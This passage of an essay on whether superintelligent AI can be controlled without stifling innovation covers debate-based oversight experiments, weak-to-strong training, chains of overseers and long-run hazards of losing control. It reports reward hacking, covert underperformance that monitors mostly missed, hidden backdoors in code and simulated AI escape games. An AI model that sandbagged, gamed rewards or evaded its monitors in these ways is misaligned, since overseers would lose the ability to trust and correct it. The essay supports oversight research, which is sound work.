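| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

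The two small changes could be due to chance, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The Gemini result is the most encouraging for weak overseers because Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet judged solutions much better with a critic's help. Most of the improvement in the three successful pairs came from rejecting wrong solutions. Accepting a wrong solution is the more important error to avoid if the judge's verdicts will be used as rewards.

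Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% of the time with one.

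Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The critics could also take whichever side they believed, so the experiment is better evidence about honest help than about resisting deception. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, although in the theory of debate it is the later rebuttals that narrow a dispute to something the judge can decide.

Carro and colleagues tested human judges in five experiments with 507 participants. In the debates, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and another copy defended a false one. People who read a debate went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the true or the false statement, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

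The improvement is statistically significant, but an overseer who is right 57.6% of the time does only slightly better than random guessing. The group that read debates also happened to start well below 50%, so a debate that confused readers and left them guessing at random would have raised its score too. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, reached 65.3% accuracy.

Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which might be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore slightly too negative about AI judges. Many of the AI judges also had much more knowledge of the topics than the human judges did, so a debate could add less.

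Panels of seven AI judges were no more accurate than panels of three. The choice of judges mattered more than their number. On seven-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On panels of different models, which also had different personas, minority judges gave up correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. AI overseers meant to correct one another should probably not be copies of the same model.

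One weakness of human overseers is that they come to trust a system that is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. The two simple aids they tested gave no overall advantage, although reading arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more encouraging results and concluded that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

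### Training a stronger model with a weaker judge

An overseer who can judge an agent's work can also train the agent by rewarding the work she approves of. Her mistakes then do more damage, because training makes the kinds of wrong answers she tends to approve more common. Still, OpenAI researchers showed in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, an effect known as *weak-to-strong generalization*.

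In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied what happens when such training goes on for a long time. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as another's rewards. *Reward hacking* means earning high rewards without doing the task well. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model in training also wrote critiques of solutions and earned rewards when a critique persuaded the judge to reject a solution. A comparison run used the correct answers as the training signal.

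| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only about 67% of these problems itself, so even the model it trained without a critic surpassed it. Adding a critic improved the trained model by only two percentage points, which closed 45% of the remaining gap to training on correct answers.

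After the peak, accuracy with the judge alone fell as training continued, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its best level through many more steps. In real use nobody would have the correct answers, so nobody would know when to stop training. Being able to train past the peak without losing much accuracy is therefore probably worth more than the extra two points.

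Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the critic to 150 words per critique, because in early runs without a limit it soon won almost every debate, even when the solution was correct. The limit fixed this but made it harder for the critic to explain complicated errors. They also found that an even weaker judge became unreliable sooner, but that letting the solution's author reply to the critic made up for this.

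The judge in this experiment was only slightly weaker than the model it trained, and mathematics problems have definite answers, so researchers could see when the judge was failing. Research without known answers is harder to supervise. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed a drop in the quality of a model's work.

### A chain of overseers

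Nested oversight is meant to bridge a large capability gap in small steps. People check a model slightly more capable than they are. Once they trust it, it checks a slightly more capable model, which then checks the next. This is the main answer to Yampolskiy's regress, in which every controller needs an equally capable controller of its own. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that each generation of AI that people can control will help them control the next, apparently without limit. Their essay drew several replies, including Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

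The hard part is turning each suspect model into a trusted one. If the overseer misses a problem and the model passes the check, that model still becomes the next overseer. People may also learn little from success with the early links about the link where a model first surpasses every human expert. From then on, they have to rely on the previous model's judgment.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how likely such a chain is to hold. They treat each check as a game between an overseer and the agent it oversees, and give both players Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rate players. If the agent's score is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

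*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

An overseer with the same score as its opponent wins half its games. One that is 400 points behind wins about 9%, and one that is 400 points ahead wins about 91%.

These scores measure skill at one game. To relate skill to general capability, Engels and colleagues assume that skill stays flat until a player is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly with capability, and flattens again when extra intelligence stops helping, as in tic-tac-toe. This relationship can differ between overseers and agents, so a game may favour one side even when both are equally capable.

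They fitted these lines to language models playing four games and calculated how often the best chain would succeed if the final agent were 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out with the other villagers which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
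| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate looks much higher than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. More capable judges won more debates, while more capable debaters were not more persuasive, which is a good sign for debate. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often produced a flaw that worked. Their working flaws were no harder to notice.

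These percentages are not forecasts for superintelligence. The models in the study spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The researchers also told the models to act as adversaries, and an agent with its own reasons to resist oversight might behave differently.

### How many links a chain should have

Every link has to hold, so the model multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the final agent is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of capability adds one point of skill on both sides. Suppose also that the game gives the overseer a built-in advantage of 400 points, meaning that she would win about 91% of the time against an equally capable agent. If the chain has *n* equal steps, each agent is 800/*n* points more capable than its overseer, and the chain holds with probability

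[1 / (1 + 10^((800/*n* − 400)/400))]^*n*.

Without the built-in advantage, the −400 disappears from the formula.

| Steps | Each link, with the advantage | Whole chain, with the advantage | Each link, without it | Whole chain, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 9% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 36% | 0.03% |

Shorter steps make each link more reliable but add more links that can fail. With the advantage, four steps are best. Eight are worse because there are twice as many links and each is only a little more reliable. Without the advantage, every overseer is more likely to lose than to win, however short the steps are, so adding steps makes the chain more likely to fail.

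A larger built-in advantage helps far more than a longer chain. If the advantage were 800 points instead of 400, the best chain would hold about 88% of the time. If the advantage stayed at 400 and the total gap doubled to 1,600 points, the best chain would need eight steps and would hold only 11% of the time. Belrose and Pope may be right that each generation can help control the next, but the process could continue indefinitely only if the steps became more reliable as the chain grew.

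Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the links fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may not. If failures tend to occur together, the chance of no failure is higher than the product. The calculation also treats any failure as final, but if people discover that the third model is faulty before it can do serious harm, they can go back to the second and try again. On the other hand, an overseer that sides with its successor may be much less reliable than its Elo score implies.

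An overseer's built-in advantage depends largely on what she asks the agent to produce. Freivalds' test lets her catch a wrong answer with near certainty, however capable the agent is. Computer-checked mathematical proofs give her a similar advantage. The grid operator could get some of this advantage by running the storm plan through a simulator that stops whenever a hospital loses power. She still wouldn't understand step 600, but she would know what it did in the simulation. The check would be only as good as the simulator, and it would work only if the planner couldn't alter the simulator.

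Even if every link in a chain is reliable, the people at its start can check only the first model themselves. Suppose the eighth model approves step 600, its overseer agrees, and the operator thinks both are wrong. She may well be mistaken, and the chain gives her good reason to reconsider. But she controls the eighth model only if it stops when she tells it to, even when its overseer has told it to continue.

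## Whether constraint prevents innovation

The grid operator's power to order a stop doesn't restrict the system until she uses it. Other constraints apply all the time, and according to the dilemma, an intelligence working under them cannot innovate. That strict claim is hard to defend, since Yampolskiy himself expects a system that can only fold proteins to help cure diseases. It is more useful to ask which constraints reduce the number of new ideas an overseer gets, and by how much.

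The operator could constrain the storm planner's goals, its methods, its actions or the outputs she accepts from it.

| What she constrains | Example | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Keep every hospital and pumping station supplied | Ideas for anything else, such as a cheaper grid |
| Methods | Use only the procedures in the engineers' manual | Any plan that needs a procedure nobody has thought of |
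| Actions | Print the plan and touch nothing | Plans that need a trial on the live grid |
| Accepted outputs | Pass every test in a simulator | Good plans that the simulator gets wrong |

Rules about methods are the most likely to prevent innovation, because they can include only procedures people already know, and an innovation is by definition something the controller could not have specified in advance. A goal leaves the planner free to choose its own method, unless the goal is so detailed that it amounts to a method. Limits on actions hinder innovation little unless the planner needs to experiment. How much limits on outputs hinder it depends on how good the test of those outputs is.

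The loss from a constraint also depends on how value is spread among the agent's ideas. Suppose the agent has 100 ideas and a constraint removes 90 of them at random. If the ideas' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the value of the best one typically falls from about 0.99 to 0.93, a small loss. If most of the value instead lies in a few rare ideas, so that an idea has only a 1-in-*v* chance of being worth more than *v*, the value of the best one typically falls from about 145 to about 15. A constraint that removed the strangest ideas first could be worse than a random one.

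### Searching without a destination

A company that wants a better image classifier can write its goal as a number to maximise, but nobody can do this for an idea whose value people haven't recognised yet. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses systems that might find such ideas through *open-ended search*, in which the designer sets up conditions where new things keep appearing, as in biological evolution. In Tierra, an early example, self-copying programs competed inside a computer's memory. The designer wrote the first program, and its descendants evolved into parasites and then into parasites of those parasites.

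Such a designer has only indirect influence. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what she ultimately wants, the incentives she writes into the system, and the incentives its agents develop for themselves. In ordinary training, the written incentives nearly always translate what she wants directly, while in open-ended search they are a guess about which conditions will eventually produce it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare her to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without choosing the products.

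They also argue that departing from the original objective can be good. People evolved to reason because it helped them survive and reproduce, then used reason for art, justice and much else that doesn't help them reproduce. A controller who had held them strictly to evolution's objective would have prevented most of what they now value. This is the best argument that innovation sometimes needs freedom to change goals as well as methods. But people judge these results by their own values, and an overseer might be much less pleased with what her agent came to value.

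Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between control and creativity with a thought experiment in which two societies try to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they tell each other. The agency would probably slow progress a great deal, while the open society might also discover and publish better ways to make biological weapons. Both societies have the same goal, so the comparison is about constraints on methods and information. They leave open whether the tension can be resolved.

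Their biological examples suggest that selecting among results is easier than predicting them. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations by choosing which animals reproduced, without needing to know what makes a fox tame. They could look at each fox before deciding whether to keep it. The people who released cane toads in Australia had to predict the result, and they couldn't take the toads back. The toads did great ecological damage and didn't solve the problem they were released to solve.

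*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adds that constraints that suited an open-ended system early on may stop working as it changes. Its overseers would have to keep revising them, so they couldn't know at the start how much the constraints would eventually limit the system's creativity.

### What safety training costs

Researchers have measured a more ordinary trade-off in current models, which developers may train first to reason and then to behave safely. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that learning to reason made models less safe, and that safety training then restored their safety but made them reason less well.

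*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning score from before safety training to after it. For a model that solved 80 of 100 problems before and 74 after, the tax would be 6 points. If the score didn't change, the tax would be zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes. That definition assumes an answer to the most interesting question, which is whether safety training has to cause a loss at all.

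The survey describes some evidence for a trade-off. When researchers trained a reasoning model on each of two safety datasets, the dataset that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities. Another team found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. Merging models was the best remedy that team tried, but a slight loss remained.

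Other researchers have tried to prevent the damage. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards behaviour that a program can verify. If the tax depends on the data and the method, it looks more like an engineering problem than a law about intelligence.

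These tests also measure reasoning rather than innovation, because they mostly count correct answers to problems that somebody has already solved. Neither a slightly lower score nor an unchanged one shows whether a model has become less inventive.

Some evidence suggests that training models to be helpful and safe makes them duller. In 2025 Peter West and Christopher Potts compared models before and after this training on tasks that reward unpredictability, and the trained models did worse. When asked for random numbers, they chose 7 too often, and in some positions of games such as rock-paper-scissors they were almost completely predictable. Their poems were more pleasant but less original.

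Some of the lost variety seems recoverable. Later that year, a team including Jiayi Zhang and Weiyan Shi asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. The team attributed much of the sameness to the people who rate answers during training, who tend to prefer familiar text. That preference has little to do with safety, so developers could in principle drop it without giving up any control.

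### An agent who expects his principal to overrule him

Constraints can also discourage an agent from looking for new ideas. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A boss who knows little about the options will usually approve whatever her subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has real authority even though she could overrule him.

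In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. The agent chooses an effort *e*, which is also his probability of finding out what every project is worth. The principal finds out with probability *E*. If she keeps formal authority, she picks her favourite project when she is informed and approves his favourite when only he is informed. If she delegates authority, he picks his favourite whenever he is informed, and her favourite goes ahead only if she is informed and he isn't.

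Suppose she is informed half the time, and his effort costs him *e*²/2. He gets 1 from his own favourite project and 0.5 from hers. If she keeps authority, his average gain is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*e* − *e*²/2,

which is highest at *e* = 0.5. If she delegates, it is

*e* + (1 − *e*) × 0.5 × 0.5 − *e*²/2,

which is highest at *e* = 0.75. He works harder because she can no longer overrule him once he has done the work.

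If her favourite project is worth 1 to her and his is worth α, she gets 0.5 + 0.25α on average by keeping authority and 0.125 + 0.75α by delegating.

| Value α of his favourite project to her | Her payoff if she keeps authority | Her payoff if she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| 0.9 | 0.725 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.875 |

Delegation benefits the principal only when α is above 0.75. Below that, she does better keeping the power to overrule the agent, even though the agent then tries less hard. The example fixes her chance of being informed at one half, but in the full model she chooses how hard to investigate. After delegating the decision, she investigates less and so is less likely to be informed.

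If the principal is informed only 10% of the time, the same formulas give an agent's effort of 0.9 when she keeps authority and 0.95 when she delegates. Keeping the final say then reduces the agent's initiative only slightly, because she rarely knows enough to overrule the agent. The grid operator is in a similar position when she approves 900 steps that she can't follow. Aghion and Tirole assume that the agent's favourite project is always worth something to the principal, so she benefits even when she approves one she doesn't understand, but an overseer of AI can't safely make that assumption.

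Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct. A manager behaves better when his principal watches him more closely for embezzlement, but he has less reason to look for good projects when she is ready to replace them with her own. A list of forbidden actions may therefore reduce innovation much less than a rule that somebody must approve every idea. They also describe a compromise in which the agent can start a project without permission. The principal can stop it later, but she loses something by doing so, so she steps in only when a lot is at stake.

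It is unclear whether AI systems lose initiative in the same way. A model doesn't get tired, and its developers can train it to try hard whether or not anyone accepts its ideas. But the drop in quality that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed suggests that overseers can't assume a model is trying hard.

### People who work within limits

People often create good work under severe constraints. Dr. Seuss wrote *Green Eggs and Ham* (1960) with only 50 different words after his publisher bet that he couldn't. The psychologist Catrinel Haught-Tromp named a hypothesis after the book. In experiments she published in 2017, people wrote more creative two-line rhymes for occasions such as birthdays when they had to include a particular noun.

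Removing options can't improve the best one, but it can still help people find a better one, because they never consider most of their options. They tend to settle for the first decent rhyme they think of, and having to use an awkward noun makes them look further. An agent that already searched its options thoroughly would gain less from a constraint, so a superintelligence might not benefit as people do.

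Oguz Acar, Murat Tarakci and Daan van Knippenberg reviewed 145 studies of constraints and creativity in 2019. They concluded that moderate constraints tend to help, while severe ones stifle new ideas. The effect also depends on what the constraint applies to. Teresa Amabile, who studies creativity at work, advises managers to set goals for their staff but let them decide how to reach them. In an experiment she and Judith Gitomer published in 1984, children who chose their own materials made more creative collages than children whose materials the researchers chose.

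These studies are evidence that a constrained mind can innovate. Because nobody in them was trying to escape the constraints, they don't show that the same constraints would hold an agent that wanted to.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a better test, because we can check a proof by computer without trusting or understanding whoever found it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that what is now called the zeta function is zero only at some well-understood points and at points on one particular line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The conjecture became the most famous open problem in mathematics.

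On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He had guided the work towards a setting that resembled a simpler problem, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* constructions called theta lifts, an idea that Alpöge singled out and expected to astonish other mathematicians.

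Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. This was probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had checked four things:

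1. **The statement.** Experts had already vetted the version of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people reported that it compiled correctly.
3. **The match between them.** Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement and not some similar one.
4. **The steps.** Several proof checkers accepted the whole proof, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

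Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The communities also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. Anyone receiving 17 million lines from an untrusted agent would want to take the same precaution.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and an independently written checker accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. The proof also covers a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions. Rubinstein used Claude to run the checks even though Claude had helped produce the proof, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and he published his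 scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still reduced the argument to 13 hypotheses without proving them. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that Riemann was right before they could properly explain why, which would not have been possible if they had accepted only steps they could follow.

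### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Six weeks earlier, on 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

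One manuscript proved that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer parts of the region where they might have been, which make up a quarter of that region. It describes its main contribution as making two existing methods work together. Most mathematicians would be delighted to have proved this. If it counts as innovation, an agent can innovate by combining things people already know.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains why this doesn't mean that a computer had checked 45% of the main results, which OpenAI had never claimed. Of about 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that did not even state the manuscript's main theorem. For instance, one manuscript proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary.

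The statement being proved can also be wrong. The post gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Lean accepts the example as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No valid proof of it could exist, but a subtler mistake might leave a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the intended one. Someone has to read the statement to check it, and for some theorems this means reading thousands of lines of definitions.

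OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 others needed repairs, which they call normal in research mathematics.

Lean code is also becoming much easier to produce. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which people had expected to take years. Requiring checkable proofs would once have stopped most mathematicians from publishing anything, but it may soon be a minor inconvenience for a capable model.

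### What the checker constrains and what it leaves free

Mathematicians who use a Lean checker constrain only the finished proof, which must derive the agreed statement from the axioms by valid steps. The checker accepts any valid proof, however long or ugly, including one that uses ideas nobody has seen before. The model can find those ideas by analogy, by trial and error, or through a misunderstanding that happened to help.

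This combination produced a proof that its overseers could not have specified in advance, so constrained intelligence can innovate. A defender of the dilemma could reply that the constraints were mild, and that people had chosen the question 167 years earlier. It is also unclear how large the capability gap was, since Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician working without AI, had an unfinished draft of about 900 pages proposing a different proof. As with Freivalds' test, the gap matters less here than in most oversight, but a more capable prover might find a bug in a checker. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, so it helps to use several checkers written by different people.

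Fixing the goal did not stop Claude from finding something else either. In earlier work, Anthropic asked it to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a different result about the zeta function, volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist check it. An overseer who accepted only a resolution of the hypothesis would have discarded that result. A goal can therefore be narrow without preventing much innovation, as long as people are willing to consider the agent's other findings.

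Checking a proof doesn't control how an agent behaves while searching for it. Williams recalls a scenario of Bostrom's in which an AI agent, asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, turns the solar system into computing hardware. Lean would still accept that agent's proof if it were valid. People need separate limits on what an agent can do, but in mathematics these can be very strict, because a model with enough computing power can search for a proof without internet access, money or control of machinery.

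### Where there is no cheap check

Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams is less sure, and suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems while still struggling to plan a wedding. Even if Yudkowsky is right, many important ideas are hard to test.

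Some innovations, such as new drugs, can be tested only by acting in the world. A model can fail at a proof a million times without hurting anyone, but a failed storm plan could cut off a hospital. Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether a search could find good results without ever trying a catastrophic one, and what it would have to give up to do so.

Suppose that out of every 1,000 untested designs, 10 succeed and one causes a disaster. A cautious screening rule stops 90% of the disasters but also rejects half of the successes. The overseer now gets 50 successes for each disaster instead of 10, but she needs twice as many designs to get the same number of successes. Here control does reduce innovation, and only a better screening rule can give her more of both. If each trial also needs her approval, that chokepoint adds delay.

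Simulators help to reduce the effort of screening. But Ecoffet and colleagues warn that agents that do well in simulation can fail in reality, because the simulator leaves something out. They suggest training in a crude simulator and testing in a more accurate one, to see how much performance drops. The operator could do this with the storm planner, although even the better simulator might be wrong about an unusual storm. The plans most likely to expose its errors are those least like anything her engineers have tried, and these may include the most inventive.

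In other fields, people can examine a result for years and still not know its value. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that AI researchers long failed to see the potential of deep neural networks. A funding agency that required clear evidence of value would have rejected research on them. Scientists get around this problem partly by letting rival schools pursue different ideas at the same time, so somebody is always working on an idea that most experts consider not worth pursuing.

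A computer-checked theorem may still be worthless, because Lean shows only that a statement is true. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) welcomes a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into checkable form, but warns that doing it badly would waste resources and probably cause lasting damage. Deciding what to formalise, and how, still takes mathematical judgement.

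The dilemma is most serious for ideas that are hard to judge and hard to undo. If a superintelligence proposed a new system of government, voters could reject everything unfamiliar and lose most of what it had to offer, or accept something they couldn't assess. They might need decades to find out whether it worked, and by then they might be unable to go back. Trying it in one town first would help, but it would miss any problems that didn't show up there.

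## What control without an end date requires

If people need decades to find out whether a superintelligence's idea was good, they must stay in control for that long to act on the answer. Indefinite control requires much more, because control must not fail in any decade.

### Adding up the hazards

Suppose the hazard rate, the chance that control fails for good in a given year, is 1%. The chance that control lasts a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, the chance of lasting a millennium is about the same. Cutting the rate to a tenth makes control last about ten times as long, but at any constant rate above zero, the chance that it lasts forever is zero.

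Eubanks (2008) asks in *Survival Strategies* what would let anything last for ever, from a species to the data on a hard drive. The chance of failure each year has to fall fast enough that the chances for all years add up to a finite total. If the chance of losing control starts at 1% and halves every year, the total is 2%, and control has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. If the chance is 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, then 0.5%, then 0.33%), it also keeps falling, but the total grows without limit, so control is certain to fail eventually.

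| Hazard each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.1% at first, growing by 3% a year | 54% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 95% | 93% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Eventual failure can be very far off, though. If the hazard each year is 1% divided by the number of the year, the cumulative chance of failure takes roughly 10^30 years to reach one half, which would satisfy almost everyone. A proof that control must eventually fail is therefore a weak objection unless it indicates roughly when. A rising hazard is far more serious. In the third row, the initial hazard is a tenth of that in the first, yet control has almost no chance of lasting two centuries.

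Continually adding backups can make the hazard fall. Eubanks imagines data on a drive that has an even chance of surviving each year. If the owner adds one more drive every year and replaces any that fail, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting for ever, because the chance that every drive fails in the same year shrinks so quickly. But this works only if the drives fail independently. Any constant chance of an event that destroys them all, such as a comet, reduces the chance of lasting for ever to zero. An overseer who adds a new safeguard every year has the same problem if one agent can try to defeat all of them at once, or if they all rely on the same model.

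People also couldn't learn from their record alone that the hazard was low enough. A century without a failure is good evidence only against hazards above about 3% a year, since control with a 3% hazard would have about a 5% chance of lasting that long. Equally good evidence against a hazard of 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without a failure.

### What would raise or lower the hazard

The economist Li Gan models the hazard of an AI catastrophe, which includes loss of control, as the sum of two dangers. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calls the danger of having systems of a given capability in use the *state hazard*, and the danger of moving to a more capable system, whose properties nobody knows yet, the *step hazard*. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

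hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*).

In his illustrative numbers, a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every level of capability by about 0.36. If capability froze and the research went on at that pace for ever, each year would be 0.36 times as dangerous as the year before, and all the years together would carry only about 1.55 times the hazard of the first. That is a finite sum, so indefinite control would be possible. But it requires researchers never to run out of useful things to discover about the same systems. If capability keeps growing instead, the hazard falls only if knowledge grows fast enough to make up for it. In Gan's full-speed scenario it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe is 75% over 18 months, and three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three, when capability rises fastest. (The 75% is an input that he took from a scenario by the AI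 Futures Project.)

Better tools and learning from failures should both lower the hazard. But people can learn only from failures they notice and survive, and a good record can mislead them. In a game Eubanks describes, it is safe to play on every odd-numbered turn except odd multiples of 999. A player who has learned only that odd turns are safe survives 499 times and dies on turn 999. The grid operator who has approved 499 good storm plans can't tell from the record alone whether she is in the same position as that player.

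According to Eubanks, something can last either by being numerous or by being smart. A species can survive losing most of its members, but a single civilisation has to foresee each fatal danger, so it has to keep getting better at prediction. This is difficult if it has to change itself to improve, because a change might damage whatever had kept it safe. An overseer who replaces her monitoring software with a more capable model every year takes this risk each time, and so does an agent that rewrites itself.

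Reliable systems can also raise the hazard by making people depend on them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model people who either rely on AI or make a sacrifice to stay able to manage without it. Only the independent people survive when the AI fails. The share of independent people that natural selection favours equals the probability of a failure in a generation divided by the size of the sacrifice. If the sacrifice is 30%, failures in 12% of generations would sustain an independent share of 40%, but failures in 3% would sustain only 10%. In one of their examples, people can penalise disobedient AI systems strongly enough only if at least 40% of people are independent, so more reliable AI would leave them with too little control.

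Selection across human generations is slow, and Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions. A grid company could lose the skill of planning by hand much faster, because after ten years without a bad storm plan, its managers would find it hard to justify keeping a team of engineers who have it.

### Competition between those who keep control and those who loosen it

Managers would find it even harder if a rival had already dismissed its engineers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their civilisation in this way without any AI system seizing power. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would be slower and more expensive than those that let AI decide, and countries would face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

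A small growth advantage, if it lasts, is enough for companies without careful oversight to take over most of an industry. Suppose companies with careful oversight start with 99% of the industry and grow by 2% a year, while the other 1% grows by 5%. After a century, the careful companies still have about 85% of the industry. After two centuries, they have 23%.

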